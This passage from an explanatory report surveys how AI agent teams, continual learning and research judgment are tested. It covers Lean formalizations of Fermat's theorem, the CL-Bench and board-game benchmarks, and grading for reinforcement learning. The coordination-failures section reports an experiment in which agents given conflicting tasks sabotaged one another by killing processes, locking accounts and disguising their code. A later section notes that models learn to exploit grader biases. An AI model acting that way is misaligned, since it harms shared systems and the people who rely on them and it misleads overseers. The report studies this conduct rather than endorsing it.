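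The self-organized teams edited the same files at the same time, rewrote each other's work and started parts before the ones those parts depended on were ready. They failed a median of 19 tests, compared with 4 for teams with assigned work. Their one advantage was that quick agents could take over work from slow ones.

Assigning the work didn't help much on the most sequential jobs, where teams used 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent and were only 1.13 times as fast. The parts were tiny, though, so coordination probably took a larger share of the time than it would in a project lasting weeks.

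### Fermat's Last Theorem, twice

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, published in September 2026, reports that dozens of Claude agents formalized a proof of the theorem in 11 days. Mathematicians had expected this to take years. Formalizing a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step, including the many that human authors skip. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* for any whole number *n* greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995.

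The first attempts failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project. They also duplicated each other's work, according to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026). The effort succeeded after the team switched to Prove2Me, a Columbia University platform that keeps a graph of every statement and the smaller statements it depends on. Any agent could split a statement into pieces or look up which unproved pieces were ready to work on. Each statement and each proof had its own file, so agents rarely needed to edit the same one.

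The agents also checked each other's work. According to Anthropic's day-by-day record, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, they usually checked whether a statement was true as written before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early. They were much worse at planning. On the fifth morning, the agents estimated in their shared plan that the rest of Mazur's theorem, a major component, would take one to three weeks, but they finished it that evening.

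People wrote no mathematics, and no Lean except the one-line statement of the goal. A researcher occasionally set priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish Mazur's theorem soon. People also chose the platform after the first attempts failed, which was probably their most important contribution during the project. The agents built on a good deal of earlier human work, including Wiles's argument, Lean's main library of mathematics and 106 files that they adapted from two other projects.

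In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described a repeat without Prove2Me or a researcher giving directions. One lead and 999 helpers, all running an early version of Fable 5.2, reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours. The lead was instructed to split up the problem and the helpers to expect work from it, but the agents organized the rest themselves. They used an ordinary Postgres database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work, and submitted proofs to a shared code repository, where a program checked them. The harness sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining, with encouragement to keep going.

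The repeat was about nine times as fast as the original and used a third as many output tokens, but the larger team can't explain all of those gains. The model was also newer, and the agents started with the necessary definitions, 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved, and a list of 60 statements to prove, ending with the theorem itself. The list matters a great deal because choosing good intermediate steps is much of the planning.

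Many of the agents also probably spent much of the run waiting for Lean or for something to do. Two billion output tokens divided among 1,000 agents is 2 million each, or about 19 per second over the whole run, and current models can write considerably faster than that.

### Finite simple groups

Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's agents took 24 days to formalize the proof that mathematicians have a complete list of the finite simple groups. The proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups.

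People had a larger role in this project. Axiom's engineers and mathematicians directed the agents and gave them a blueprint of the proof at the start. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors. 新智元 reports that the work was divided into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks.

| | Fermat, first run | Fermat, repeat | Finite simple groups |
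|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | dozens | 1,000 | dozens |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours | 24 days |
| Output tokens | about 6 billion | about 2 billion | – |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | about 1.9 million | 43.1 million |
| Direction during the run | occasional priorities from a researcher | automatic reminders | engineers and mathematicians |

Line count is a poor measure of how much a team achieved, because the second Fermat proof is one-seventh as long as the first and proves the same theorem.

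Proofs suit parallel work unusually well. Once a team has stated a lemma precisely, one agent can prove it while others build on it. They don't need to know how the proof works or trust the agent that wrote it, because Lean will reject any proof with a gap. In ordinary software, by contrast, two components can each pass their own tests and still fail when connected. A lemma can still cause problems if it is false or isn't the result the team needs, so it helped to have the Fermat agents check statements first.

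Both teams also had a published proof to follow. Kevin Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalize Fermat's theorem, says in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, only about what formalization can now do. The finite simple groups project was a partial exception, because Axiom had to resolve 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record. Fixing the most serious one, in the Unbalanced Group Theorem, led to a new result in group theory. 新智元 credits that fix to the AI working with two human specialists, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon.

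### Teams and single agents on the same budget

None of these projects compared its team with a single agent given the same number of tokens, so they can't show how much the teams contributed. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison on a much smaller scale. It tested nine models, the best from the GPT-5 generation, on six benchmarks. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team: independent agents, a lead with helpers, peers in discussion, and a lead with helpers who could also talk to each other. With some gaps, the tests covered 260 combinations of model, benchmark and setup. The table shows the range of scores across the four kinds of team, relative to a single agent's score.

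| Benchmark | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% | +2% |
| Software repairs | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

Teams helped with financial analysis because agents could look into filings, news and other sources at the same time. The Minecraft tasks are short sequences in which each step depends on the last. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

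Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. This is a rough rule at best, because their statistical model explains only 37% of the variation in scores, and each combination had just 20 tasks on the two programming benchmarks. The teams' actual error rates were about 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's. The paper also reports that independent agents "amplify" errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a lead, but these figures are estimates of the extra computation that coordination failures cause.

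The budgets may not have been equal either. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) notes that Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of steps and the average number of reasoning tokens, but describe no hard limit on tokens per run. Single agents took 7.2 turns on average, and teams with a lead took 27.7. The looser limit probably favored the teams, if it favored either group, so their losses are more convincing than their gains.

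Single agents also did at least as well as teams in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), which gave both the same number of thinking tokens to answer questions that require combining several facts. Teams can lose information when they pass their reasoning along in messages, whereas a single agent has access to all its earlier reasoning.

### Many small teams

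Teams did much better in a November study of long tasks with automatic scoring. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 100 agents 12 hours each on 12 tasks, including speeding up graphics-processor code, formalizing a proof and attacking a browser. The agents ran a fairly small model, Qwen3.8-27B, and worked either alone or in ten separate teams of ten. Team members shared a forum and had no leader. In both cases only the best result counted.

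The small teams won on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average. On the four tasks where the researchers also tried a single team of 100, the ten small teams scored 8% to 30% higher than it did.

A simple model explains most of this. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve, and that a budget of *B* agents pays for *B/k* teams of size *k*. The expected best score is then

$$V = \mu_k + \sigma_k \, a_{B/k}$$

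Here *μ* is the average score of one team, *σ* is the standard deviation (how much scores vary between teams) and *a* is the bonus for picking the best of several tries. The bonus is 0 for one try, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

On a task that involved classifying the points in a network, lone agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 82. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 92. These estimates predict a 13% advantage for the teams, and the measured advantage was 17%. A single team of 100 can't benefit from picking the best of several scores, so it would do better only if its average were higher than those best scores.

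But on all four tasks, the average was lower with 100 agents than with 64. Agents copy each other, which spreads good ideas in a small team but can commit a large one to a single approach. Once, an agent posted a new best solution, and six of eight teammates handed in the same one in less than ten minutes. The evidence on large teams is thin, with one to five runs of each size. The forum's index also showed the biggest teams only the newest and unread posts.

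On all three tasks that the researchers analyzed, teams with one agent in charge did worse than both leaderless teams and agents working alone. The helpers could communicate only through the lead, and they often had to wait for it. Mieczkowski and colleagues' teams did better with assigned work, but their tasks were different. Agents writing twenty interlocking parts need someone to decide who writes which, whereas agents that are all trying to improve the same solution mainly need to hear what has worked. The 1,000 Fermat agents had a lead to divide the work and a shared database to spread what had worked.

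The results also depend on the model. When Wang and colleagues switched to a stronger one, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams still helped on hard tasks but added little on easy ones, where a few independent attempts were enough to reach the top score. Without a program to score the results, someone would also have to work out which of the ten teams did best.

### How coordination fails

Some failures appear only when agents have to build on each other's work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments from August in which groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to create a browser-based fantasy game. Every game was bad, and telling the agents which teams to form or naming one of them chief executive made little difference.

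The groups failed to cooperate in different ways. With 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes to the shared code and Claude Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but few of these became part of the game, often because they conflicted. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Claude Sonnet 5's agents shared files and still got most of their changes accepted.

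Copies of one model also tend to make the same choice. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents created code branches with the same name. When agents had to share a system that could run only a limited number of jobs, they flooded it with requests, as often as 30 times a second. A whole team sending requests that often, unlike a single agent, leaves the system almost unusable. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

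Discussion doesn't reliably bring out what each agent knows. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favored the wrong option, so choosing correctly depended on facts known to only one agent. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running other models 17% to 36% of the time, over 400 trials per model. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the difficulty lay in sharing the information and giving it enough weight.

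The most alarming failures came from conflicting instructions. Three agents each had to convert the same program to a different language, and none knew about the others. They soon began to sabotage one another by killing processes, locking accounts and disguising their own code. Mythos 5 agents eventually agreed to a truce in 98% of 120 runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. These results show that capable agents sharing a machine don't necessarily cooperate, but the setup was designed to cause conflict, so they don't show how often it would happen in a well-managed team.

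### Signs that a team adds something

A fair comparison between a team and a single agent counts all the compute each uses. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) counts each message twice, because one agent writes it and another reads it. The single agent must also use its full budget. Agents often quit early, so a harness should restart them until the budget runs out. Zheng and colleagues found that this raises scores.

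A fair comparison also requires giving the team and the single agents the same task. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 45 Mythos Preview agents with a shared forum looked for security flaws in 15 software projects. They found 266 using 27 million tokens, while agents working independently found 21 using 6.5 million. The team found about three times as many flaws per token, but it could search anywhere, whereas the independent agents had to stick to each project's core code. Within that core code, the two methods found flaws at a similar rate. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so the team still found flaws that the independent agents missed.

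Comparing one team with the best of an equal number of independent agents separates the value of cooperation from the value of extra tries. On the network task, the best of ten independent agents scored 69.1 on average, compared with 79.0 for a team of ten. The team beat the best of ten on 8 of the 12 tasks. On the other four, sharing a forum brought no advantage over ten independent attempts.

It also helps to try several team sizes. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams of about eight agents used the fewest tokens per agent to build a web application, and tokens per agent rose as coordination took up more of the work. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) shows how to estimate from a small pilot how many agents in a team contribute independent evidence. If the estimate stops rising as the team grows, the extra agents are mostly repeating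 what others have found.

Evaluators can use a team's records to measure how much of its work was useful. In the first Fermat run, about 97% of the theorems the agents proved on the platform ended up in the final proof. By contrast, the 80-agent game teams running older models discarded most of what they wrote.

Sometimes a team's only clear advantage is speed, which can be enough to justify using one. A single agent writing 100 tokens per second continuously would take about 230 days to produce the 2 billion tokens of the second Fermat run. Nobody has tested whether a single agent would reach a proof, or whether it would need fewer tokens if it did.

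## Testing whether an agent learns on the job

A single agent that spent 230 days on one formal proof would finish with the same weights it started with, whereas a mathematician would be far better at the work by then. The agent would carry over to its next theorem only what the harness had saved. It lacks continual learning, which is lasting improvement from experience while a system is in use.

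Most of the tests described so far can't detect this lack of learning, because they give each task to a newcomer, whether human or agent. In the one repository where METR compared its contractors with the maintainers, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, which gives some idea of how much familiarity with a codebase speeds up work. If a new hire closes that gap in six months and an agent never does, an agent that starts out ahead may be well behind by then.

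### Context, notes and retraining

Chen and colleagues distinguish three places where an agent's experience can persist: the context window, an external store the agent can search, and the model's weights.

The simplest way for an agent to retain what it learns is to keep everything in the context window, which works well until the window is full. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a test in which agents play a board game through text. One playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours, whereas six months in a job is about a thousand hours. Even so, agents with a limit of 250,000 tokens have to compact their history several times before they finish the game.

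Notes last longer, but someone or something has to decide what goes into them and when to look at them. According to *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026), free-text memories can become outdated, repetitive or contradictory as they grow, and large collections are hard to check. *Memory as Belief* (2026) compared several memory methods on five benchmarks with two models. Some methods did worse than using no memory, which averaged 48.2 with one model and 48.6 with the other. The paper attributes this to retrieving memories that resemble the current task but are useless for it or misleading.

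Further training on recent work is the closest to what happens in a person, and it can erase older skills. A network has no separate compartment for each skill, so the same weights serve many of them. Training on a new task moves the weights in whatever direction reduces the error on that task. If *g*<sub>new</sub> and *g*<sub>old</sub> are the gradients of the new and old errors (the directions in which each error rises fastest) and *η* is the step size, one small step changes the old error by about

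$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta \; g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}}$$

The old skill also improves if the two gradients point in similar directions, but if they point in opposing directions, the old error rises and nothing in the new data corrects it. After thousands of such steps the old skill may be lost, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Mixing old examples into the new training helps, but the developer must keep those examples and pay to train on them again. A developer who trains on customers' work must also either maintain separate weights for each customer or let one company's private practices influence the model that every customer uses.

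Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks forgetting is "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Sutton and Javed have a stake in this claim because they founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

### The case for a bottleneck

The best-known version of the argument is podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's essay *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), which argues that large companies get little humanlike labor out of language models because the models don't get better with practice. The essay compares using a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. At a student's first mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without having practiced. No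 student would learn to play the saxophone this way, however good the notes were.

Patel had spent over a hundred hours building tools to help produce the podcast, and rated the models five out of ten at jobs such as tidying transcripts and picking clips. When Patel rewrote a bad paragraph and showed the model the result, its next suggestions were good, but it lost that understanding of Patel's taste when the session ended. Summaries didn't reliably preserve what a model had learned, either. Claude Code would sometimes undo an optimization that had taken a lot of work because the summary left out the reason for it.

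Patel concluded from this that if AI progress stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would go away. Patel estimated a 50% chance that by 2032 AI would be able to learn a white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. In the same essay, Patel was very optimistic about what would follow, since copies of a model working in different jobs could pool what they learned.

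Trenton Bricken of Anthropic had told Patel nearly the opposite. Bricken thought that collecting data on white-collar tasks was easy and valuable enough for AI to automate them within five years, even if AI progress stalled. On this view, ordinary retraining is a good enough substitute for learning on the job, because each new model would already be trained to do tasks such as spreadsheet work.

*Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* turns this reply into a dilemma. Companies are paying for a supply chain of practice environments that teach models to use a browser or Excel. The piece argues that this effort is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is not imminent if they won't. The dilemma seems to overlook that practice beforehand can help even a model that learns on the job. A company might sensibly train employees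 in Excel before they start even though they could pick it up later, and a model that learns slowly would benefit even more from a head start. But Bricken's argument doesn't address a limit of retraining. Retraining can teach a model accounting, but not what one firm's finance director objected to last Thursday, unless the firm hands over that information.

Others reply that long context windows and better notes will be enough, or that companies will reorganize their work around what models can do. A person joining a company also relies heavily on documents, and an agent can read all of them in minutes. Researchers can test whether notes can replace experience.

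### What a fair test needs

A rising score over a series of jobs doesn't prove learning. The later jobs may be easier, or the agent may simply have got used to the test's commands. A test can separate these by running each agent on a series of related jobs, with and without memory, and on an equal number of unrelated jobs, also with and without memory. Here are invented success rates for such a test:

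| Series | First ten jobs | Last ten jobs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related jobs, with memory | 40% | 62% | +22 |
| Related jobs, without memory | 40% | 45% | +5 |
| Unrelated jobs, with memory | 40% | 47% | +7 |
| Unrelated jobs, without memory | 40% | 44% | +4 |

Memory adds 17 points on related jobs and 3 on unrelated ones, so about 14 points come from learning something specific to the related jobs. The headline rise of 22 points would have overstated the effect of that learning by more than half.

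The jobs must also share something the model couldn't have learned in training. If a stronger model can do them all on the first day, there is nothing to learn. Something should also change partway through, because an agent needs to be able to unlearn outdated procedures too.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) comes closest to this design. Its benchmark, CL-Bench, has six series of jobs, from working in an unfamiliar codebase to forecasting a disease outbreak. In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews. The designers have disguised names in the database, such as "vrf" for the column that shows whether a purchase was verified, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share it leaves unused. An agent that works out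 the conventions early should need far fewer queries later. Halfway through, the designers rename tables and reformat columns, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

Every system does each job twice, once with its accumulated history and once from a fresh start. The normalized gain is

$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar{r}_{\text{history}} - \bar{r}_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}_{\text{fresh}}}$$

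where the two averages are the rewards with and without history, and *r*<sub>max</sub> is the highest possible average. If an agent averages 0.40 fresh and 0.55 with its history, and the maximum is 1, it has gained 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, or 25%. This is a good measure because a job that is hard for a given system is hard in both runs. Snorkel AI (2026), introducing a talk by Asawa, put the question more simply: by the tenth problem, "did any of the first nine help?"

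CL-Bench has no series of unrelated jobs for comparison, so some of the gain it measures could come from agents learning the answer format. Domain experts did check, though, that each series contained knowledge worth reusing.

### Plain history beats the memory systems

The best system on CL-Bench was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context window and no special memory. Its gain, averaged over five runs of each series, was 25.4%, so it learned but captured only about a quarter of the available improvement.

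The same model with a notepad it had to maintain itself gained 18.2%. ACE, a dedicated memory system that updates a playbook after every job, gained 8.6% and cost the most, at $62.80 per full run. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, whose figures differ slightly from the paper's, Sonnet 4.6 with plain history cost $30.43. Claude Code, which compacts its history automatically, made the same gain with the same model but cost $38.60.

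The notepad result is worse than its gain suggests. CL-Bench also reports a reward score, on which zero is GPT-5.4's performance with no history. The notepad version of Sonnet 4.6 scored 3.5% and the plain version 22.3%. Since the notepad version had a decent gain but hardly any reward, it must have started from a low base, so keeping the notepad probably interfered with the work itself.

Agents also tended to keep early beliefs about the database after feedback had shown those beliefs to be wrong. Even agents with the full history relied too much on the latest jobs and neglected older ones that were still relevant. In both cases the agents failed to use information they already had, so a larger context window wouldn't fix the problem.

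Plain history did better on short series, though. The six series contain 301 jobs, or about 50 each, so most or all of the history fits in the context window. Notes are meant for when it no longer fits, and CL-Bench provides little evidence about that case. The models tested are also two or three releases old.

### Thirty games without improvement

Epoch AI chose Earthborne Rangers for its own test because the game is obscure enough that models probably haven't memorized it. Agents get the rulebook, a card database and a map, and they can keep notes. They are told that only the last playthroughs count, so they can experiment in the earlier ones. An expert achieves 20 of the 21 objectives.

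In July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs. They outscored models from a year earlier only because they started higher. This mildly supports Bricken's side of the argument, since retraining had raised scores and practice hadn't.

The logs show that the agents failed to learn how to limit "fatigue", which takes cards from a player's deck. The day ends when the deck runs out. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and gets 15 rounds a day, while a random player takes 3.5 and lasts about 5 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 and lasted fewer than 8 rounds, because they kept pursuing objectives without first dealing with the obstacles that were causing the fatigue. They also tried few different decks, though the best deck may achieve twice as many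 objectives as the worst. Opus 4.8 tried only a fifth to a quarter as many decks as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.1. Cai and colleagues' agents similarly kept refining their first idea for hours.

Epoch AI also ran a test similar to Patel's saxophone experiment. It gave the agents a strategy guide containing all the advice an experienced player could think of, and they achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, still far below the expert. That result seems to support Patel, but a later Epoch AI guide with a specific deck and explicit steps helped more. At least some of the problem was therefore in the notes, which is encouraging for people who want to build better ones.

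### The results change within months

An outside auditor, Generality Labs, reviewed the test at the end of July and thought it might be holding the agents back. It found that the agents' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes, and suggested forcing the agents to reorganize them regularly. Epoch AI declined because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it wants to measure. But it added a comparison with agents that get only two playthroughs and must score as high as they can immediately. The learning score is the difference between their result and that of agents with ten playthroughs.

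At the time of the audit, learning scores were zero or negative. By October, in one experimental setting, Claude Opus 5.5 was achieving five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models were gaining two or three. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs.

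These gains are probably real, but two or three objectives is not a large gain for this test. In August, changing only the point at which the harness compacted the history moved GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points and Claude Fable 5's by 11.9 in the opposite direction, a shift of between two and three objectives each. A model that seems to have learned nothing may have had the wrong memory settings, and comparing how much two models learned is even harder.

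The comparison with people is also rough. Epoch AI recruited 15 players from its benchmark designers' own networks, and two dropped out. Because people can't forget the game between playthroughs, their learning score is the difference between their first two playthroughs and their scored ones. The players knew that the early games didn't count, which may have lowered their starting scores and made their learning look larger. If so, the gap between the models and people is smaller than measured.

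GPT-6 Astra's result shows how a high score can mislead. Epoch AI reports that the model got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. This wasn't cheating, since the best human player had used the card too. An employer would value someone who found such a shortcut, but it bypassed most of what the game was supposed to test, so Epoch AI banned the card in September. The ban didn't significantly lower scores for the several other leading models checked, because none of them had worked out how to exploit the card.

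Ten playthroughs would take a person 20 to 40 hours, so even the best result covers only about the first week of a job. Longer runs of 18 playthroughs gave no sign of further learning. Epoch AI stopped doing them in September because the extra games had little effect, but it had not yet tested the models that now learn best.

### Learning inside a single task

Some tests described as measuring learning cover only part of learning on the job. ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent in unfamiliar game environments and counts the actions it needs to solve them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on the levels it completed, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline, a striking result for anyone who thinks models need far more experience than people do. Astra's overall score was 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% in another, according to EconoTimes (2026). The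 test measures whether an agent can work out how a new game works, which is part of learning a job, but not whether it would remember a month later.

ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* tracks agents' performance on very long tasks that give plenty of feedback, such as failed tests and experimental results. Average performance follows a log-sigmoid curve almost perfectly (R² = 0.998). On a logarithmic time scale, it rises slowly at first, then steeply, and then levels off. ByteDance Seed also finds that learning speed doubles about every three months across model generations.

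An average over many tasks tends to be smooth even when individual runs are jagged, so the near-perfect fit is weak evidence of how any one agent learns. The three-month doubling is harder to interpret, because a more capable model would climb faster even if it were no better at learning. Three months is also suspiciously close to METR's 3.6-month doubling time for horizons. We can't distinguish better learning from greater capability without comparing fresh and experienced agents, as CL-Bench does.

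### Tests of memory

Memory benchmarks, many of which test recall, are much more common than learning benchmarks. The survey *From Storage to Experience* (2026) distinguishes storing facts accurately from drawing general lessons from past attempts. For example, an assistant that remembers a client's address has stored a fact, while one that notices the client always rejects the first draft, and changes how it writes first drafts, has drawn a lesson from past attempts.

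Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *MemGym* that existing memory tests mostly measure how well a system retains personal details in chats, and that memory systems developed on those tests transfer poorly to coding or web browsing. Their benchmark covers tool use, research, coding and computer use, and scores memory separately from reasoning so that strong reasoning doesn't mask poor memory.

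*MemoryArena* (2026) links tasks across several sessions so that later tasks depend on what happened in earlier ones. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) uses MemoryAgentBench, which tests four skills, including learning during use and selective forgetting. Selective forgetting is worth testing because agents can hold on to outdated beliefs, as the CL-Bench agents did about the database.

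Tests in which agents improve often give them unusually good feedback. In part of *Use and Disuse* (2026), an agent learns after every answer whether it was right and sees a reference answer. Several memory systems improved with this feedback as they worked through a series of medical diagnoses, and the paper's own system, Hippocam, did best. Few employees get the correct answer after each piece of work. Chen and colleagues note that models don't reliably improve their reasoning when they correct themselves without outside evidence, so an agent that records lessons based only on its own judgment may record mistakes.

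### Products still rely on notes

The 2025 paper *A Definition of AGI* scored the leading models near zero on long-term memory. Products have since improved on this, mostly through changes to the harness. OpenAI says that repeated compaction can lose why a fix failed, a fault Patel had complained about in Claude Code. In Codex, GPT-6 Astra can instead keep notes from one context window to the next and search earlier windows for anything the notes left out. OpenAI launched this as an experimental option and planned to make it the default within weeks. It should prevent a good deal of repeated work, but it doesn't change the model's weights.

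Researchers have methods, known as test-time training, that change a model's weights while it is in use. Asawa and colleagues complain that evaluations of these methods measure how well the model predicts text, whether it absorbs inserted facts, or how it does on a new task after seeing a training set. None of these measures shows whether an agent does its fortieth job better than its first. Such a system could be entered in CL-Bench, but every system in the first round kept its weights fixed. The best test available therefore lacks the comparison that matters most to the bottleneck argument, which is between a leading model that updates its weights and the same model with good notes.

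### How far the evidence supports the claim

One of the bottleneck argument's two claims is that agents learn poorly from experience. The tests supported this well in mid-2026, but they support it less now. In less than half a year, models went from no measurable learning on the board game to gains that Ou compares with people's. In a December essay, Patel had expected gradual progress of this kind, with early versions of continual learning soon and human-level learning in another five to ten years. None of the tests comes near the six months of work in Patel's benchmark for success, so they don't settle the forecast about human-level learning.

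The evidence is weak for the other claim, that poor learning is the main thing keeping agents from doing long work in real jobs. Patel's case is based on one person's experience with podcast tools and a good analogy, and the estimate that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would go away is a guess. Since the essay appeared, the best measured time horizon has grown from under two hours to about forty hours in models whose weights stay fixed during use, so agents can now finish much longer tasks without continual learning. This doesn't refute Patel, because METR designs its tasks for newcomers, and an agent can do well on them without knowing how a particular company works.

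A direct test would have an agent work in one repository for several months, with access to its notes and history, and compare its task times with those of METR's contractors and maintainers. If the agent started at the contractors' pace and stayed there while a new human colleague got closer to the maintainers' pace, the result would provide the evidence that Patel's essay lacked.

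## Testing judgment when results are slow or hard to check

An agent that knew a codebase as well as its maintainers would still need to decide what was worth building. Research depends heavily on decisions like this, and it is hard to train or test agents on them because nobody can quickly tell a good one from a bad one. Agents have done worse than people in most of the tests so far. It is harder to tell whether they are catching up, because the tests are few and small and rely on human graders who often disagree.

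### Why models learn faster from checkable work

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same problem many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the better attempts more likely. A common form of the update is

$$\Delta\theta \propto \sum_i (r_i - \bar{r}) \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

- *θ* is the model's weights.
- *y*<sub>i</sub> is one attempt at the problem *x*, and *π* is the probability that the model produces it.
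- *r*<sub>i</sub> is the attempt's reward, and *r̄* is the average reward over all the attempts.
- The gradient ∇ is the change in the weights that would make that attempt more likely.

Suppose a model writes 16 fixes for a bug and four pass the tests. The average reward is 0.25, so each passing fix counts for +0.75 and each failing one for −0.25. Nobody has to explain what was good about the four. If all 16 fail, each counts for zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

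This takes an enormous number of scored attempts, which are easy to get when a program does the scoring. If a check takes one minute, a thousand copies of the program can score 1.44 million attempts a day. A lab that runs ten research projects at a time and waits three months for each result gets only 40 results a year. Each result is also weak evidence of whether the research direction was a good choice, because bugs and luck also affect the outcome.

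A developer can train a model without waiting for results by having a person or another model grade its research plans. Random grading errors only slow the training. If a share *ε* of the grader's yes-or-no verdicts are wrong, the average difference in reward between good and bad plans is multiplied by 1 − 2*ε*. A grader who is wrong a quarter of the time halves the difference, so detecting it takes roughly four times as many verdicts. Consistent errors are worse because the model learns to exploit them. If graders favor confident, neatly formatted plans, the plans will become more confident and neater whether or not the ideas improve.

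We should therefore expect uneven progress. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated in programming and mathematics, but warns that it may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. It is difficult to show that checkability causes this difference. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* searched transcripts of agents' work for features that might explain why agents are so much better at some tasks than others, and found little or no support for any of its hypotheses. The post attributes this mostly to the limits of its data and method. METR's time horizon tasks are all checked automatically, so they don't measure how well agents do on tasks that can't be.

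### Designing evaluations and rating arguments

In November, Kinniment and colleagues tested judgment directly. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's research, and METR's staff scored the designs. The task tests more than competent execution, because a clear and technically sound design can still measure something nobody needs to know. Faisal reports that every model was "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, while Claude Opus 5.5 is now "borderline above the bar".

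Yet METR apparently could not use any of the designs. The two news accounts, both drawing on MIT Technology Review, differ slightly: Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of the designs useful, and Faisal that none was good enough for METR to use. Faisal's version is easier to reconcile with the improved rating, because a design can be respectable work and still need too much repair, or answer a question METR has already answered. Neither account explains what standard the designs had to meet, how many people graded each one or how often the graders agreed. The safest reading is that the designs improved considerably in a year but were still not ready for use.

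In the other task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The news accounts don't identify the arguments or give scores. The November task may have used Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a dataset that fits the description and that METR used in its September evaluations. According to Epoch AI, LMCA comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, and contains 560 texts that each take a position, along with 1,461 arguments against them. The subjects include decision theory, philosophy and AI safety, where experts often dispute the answer but can still judge how good an argument is.

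A model's LMCA score is the Pearson correlation between its overall ratings, *x*, and the experts' ratings, *y*:

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

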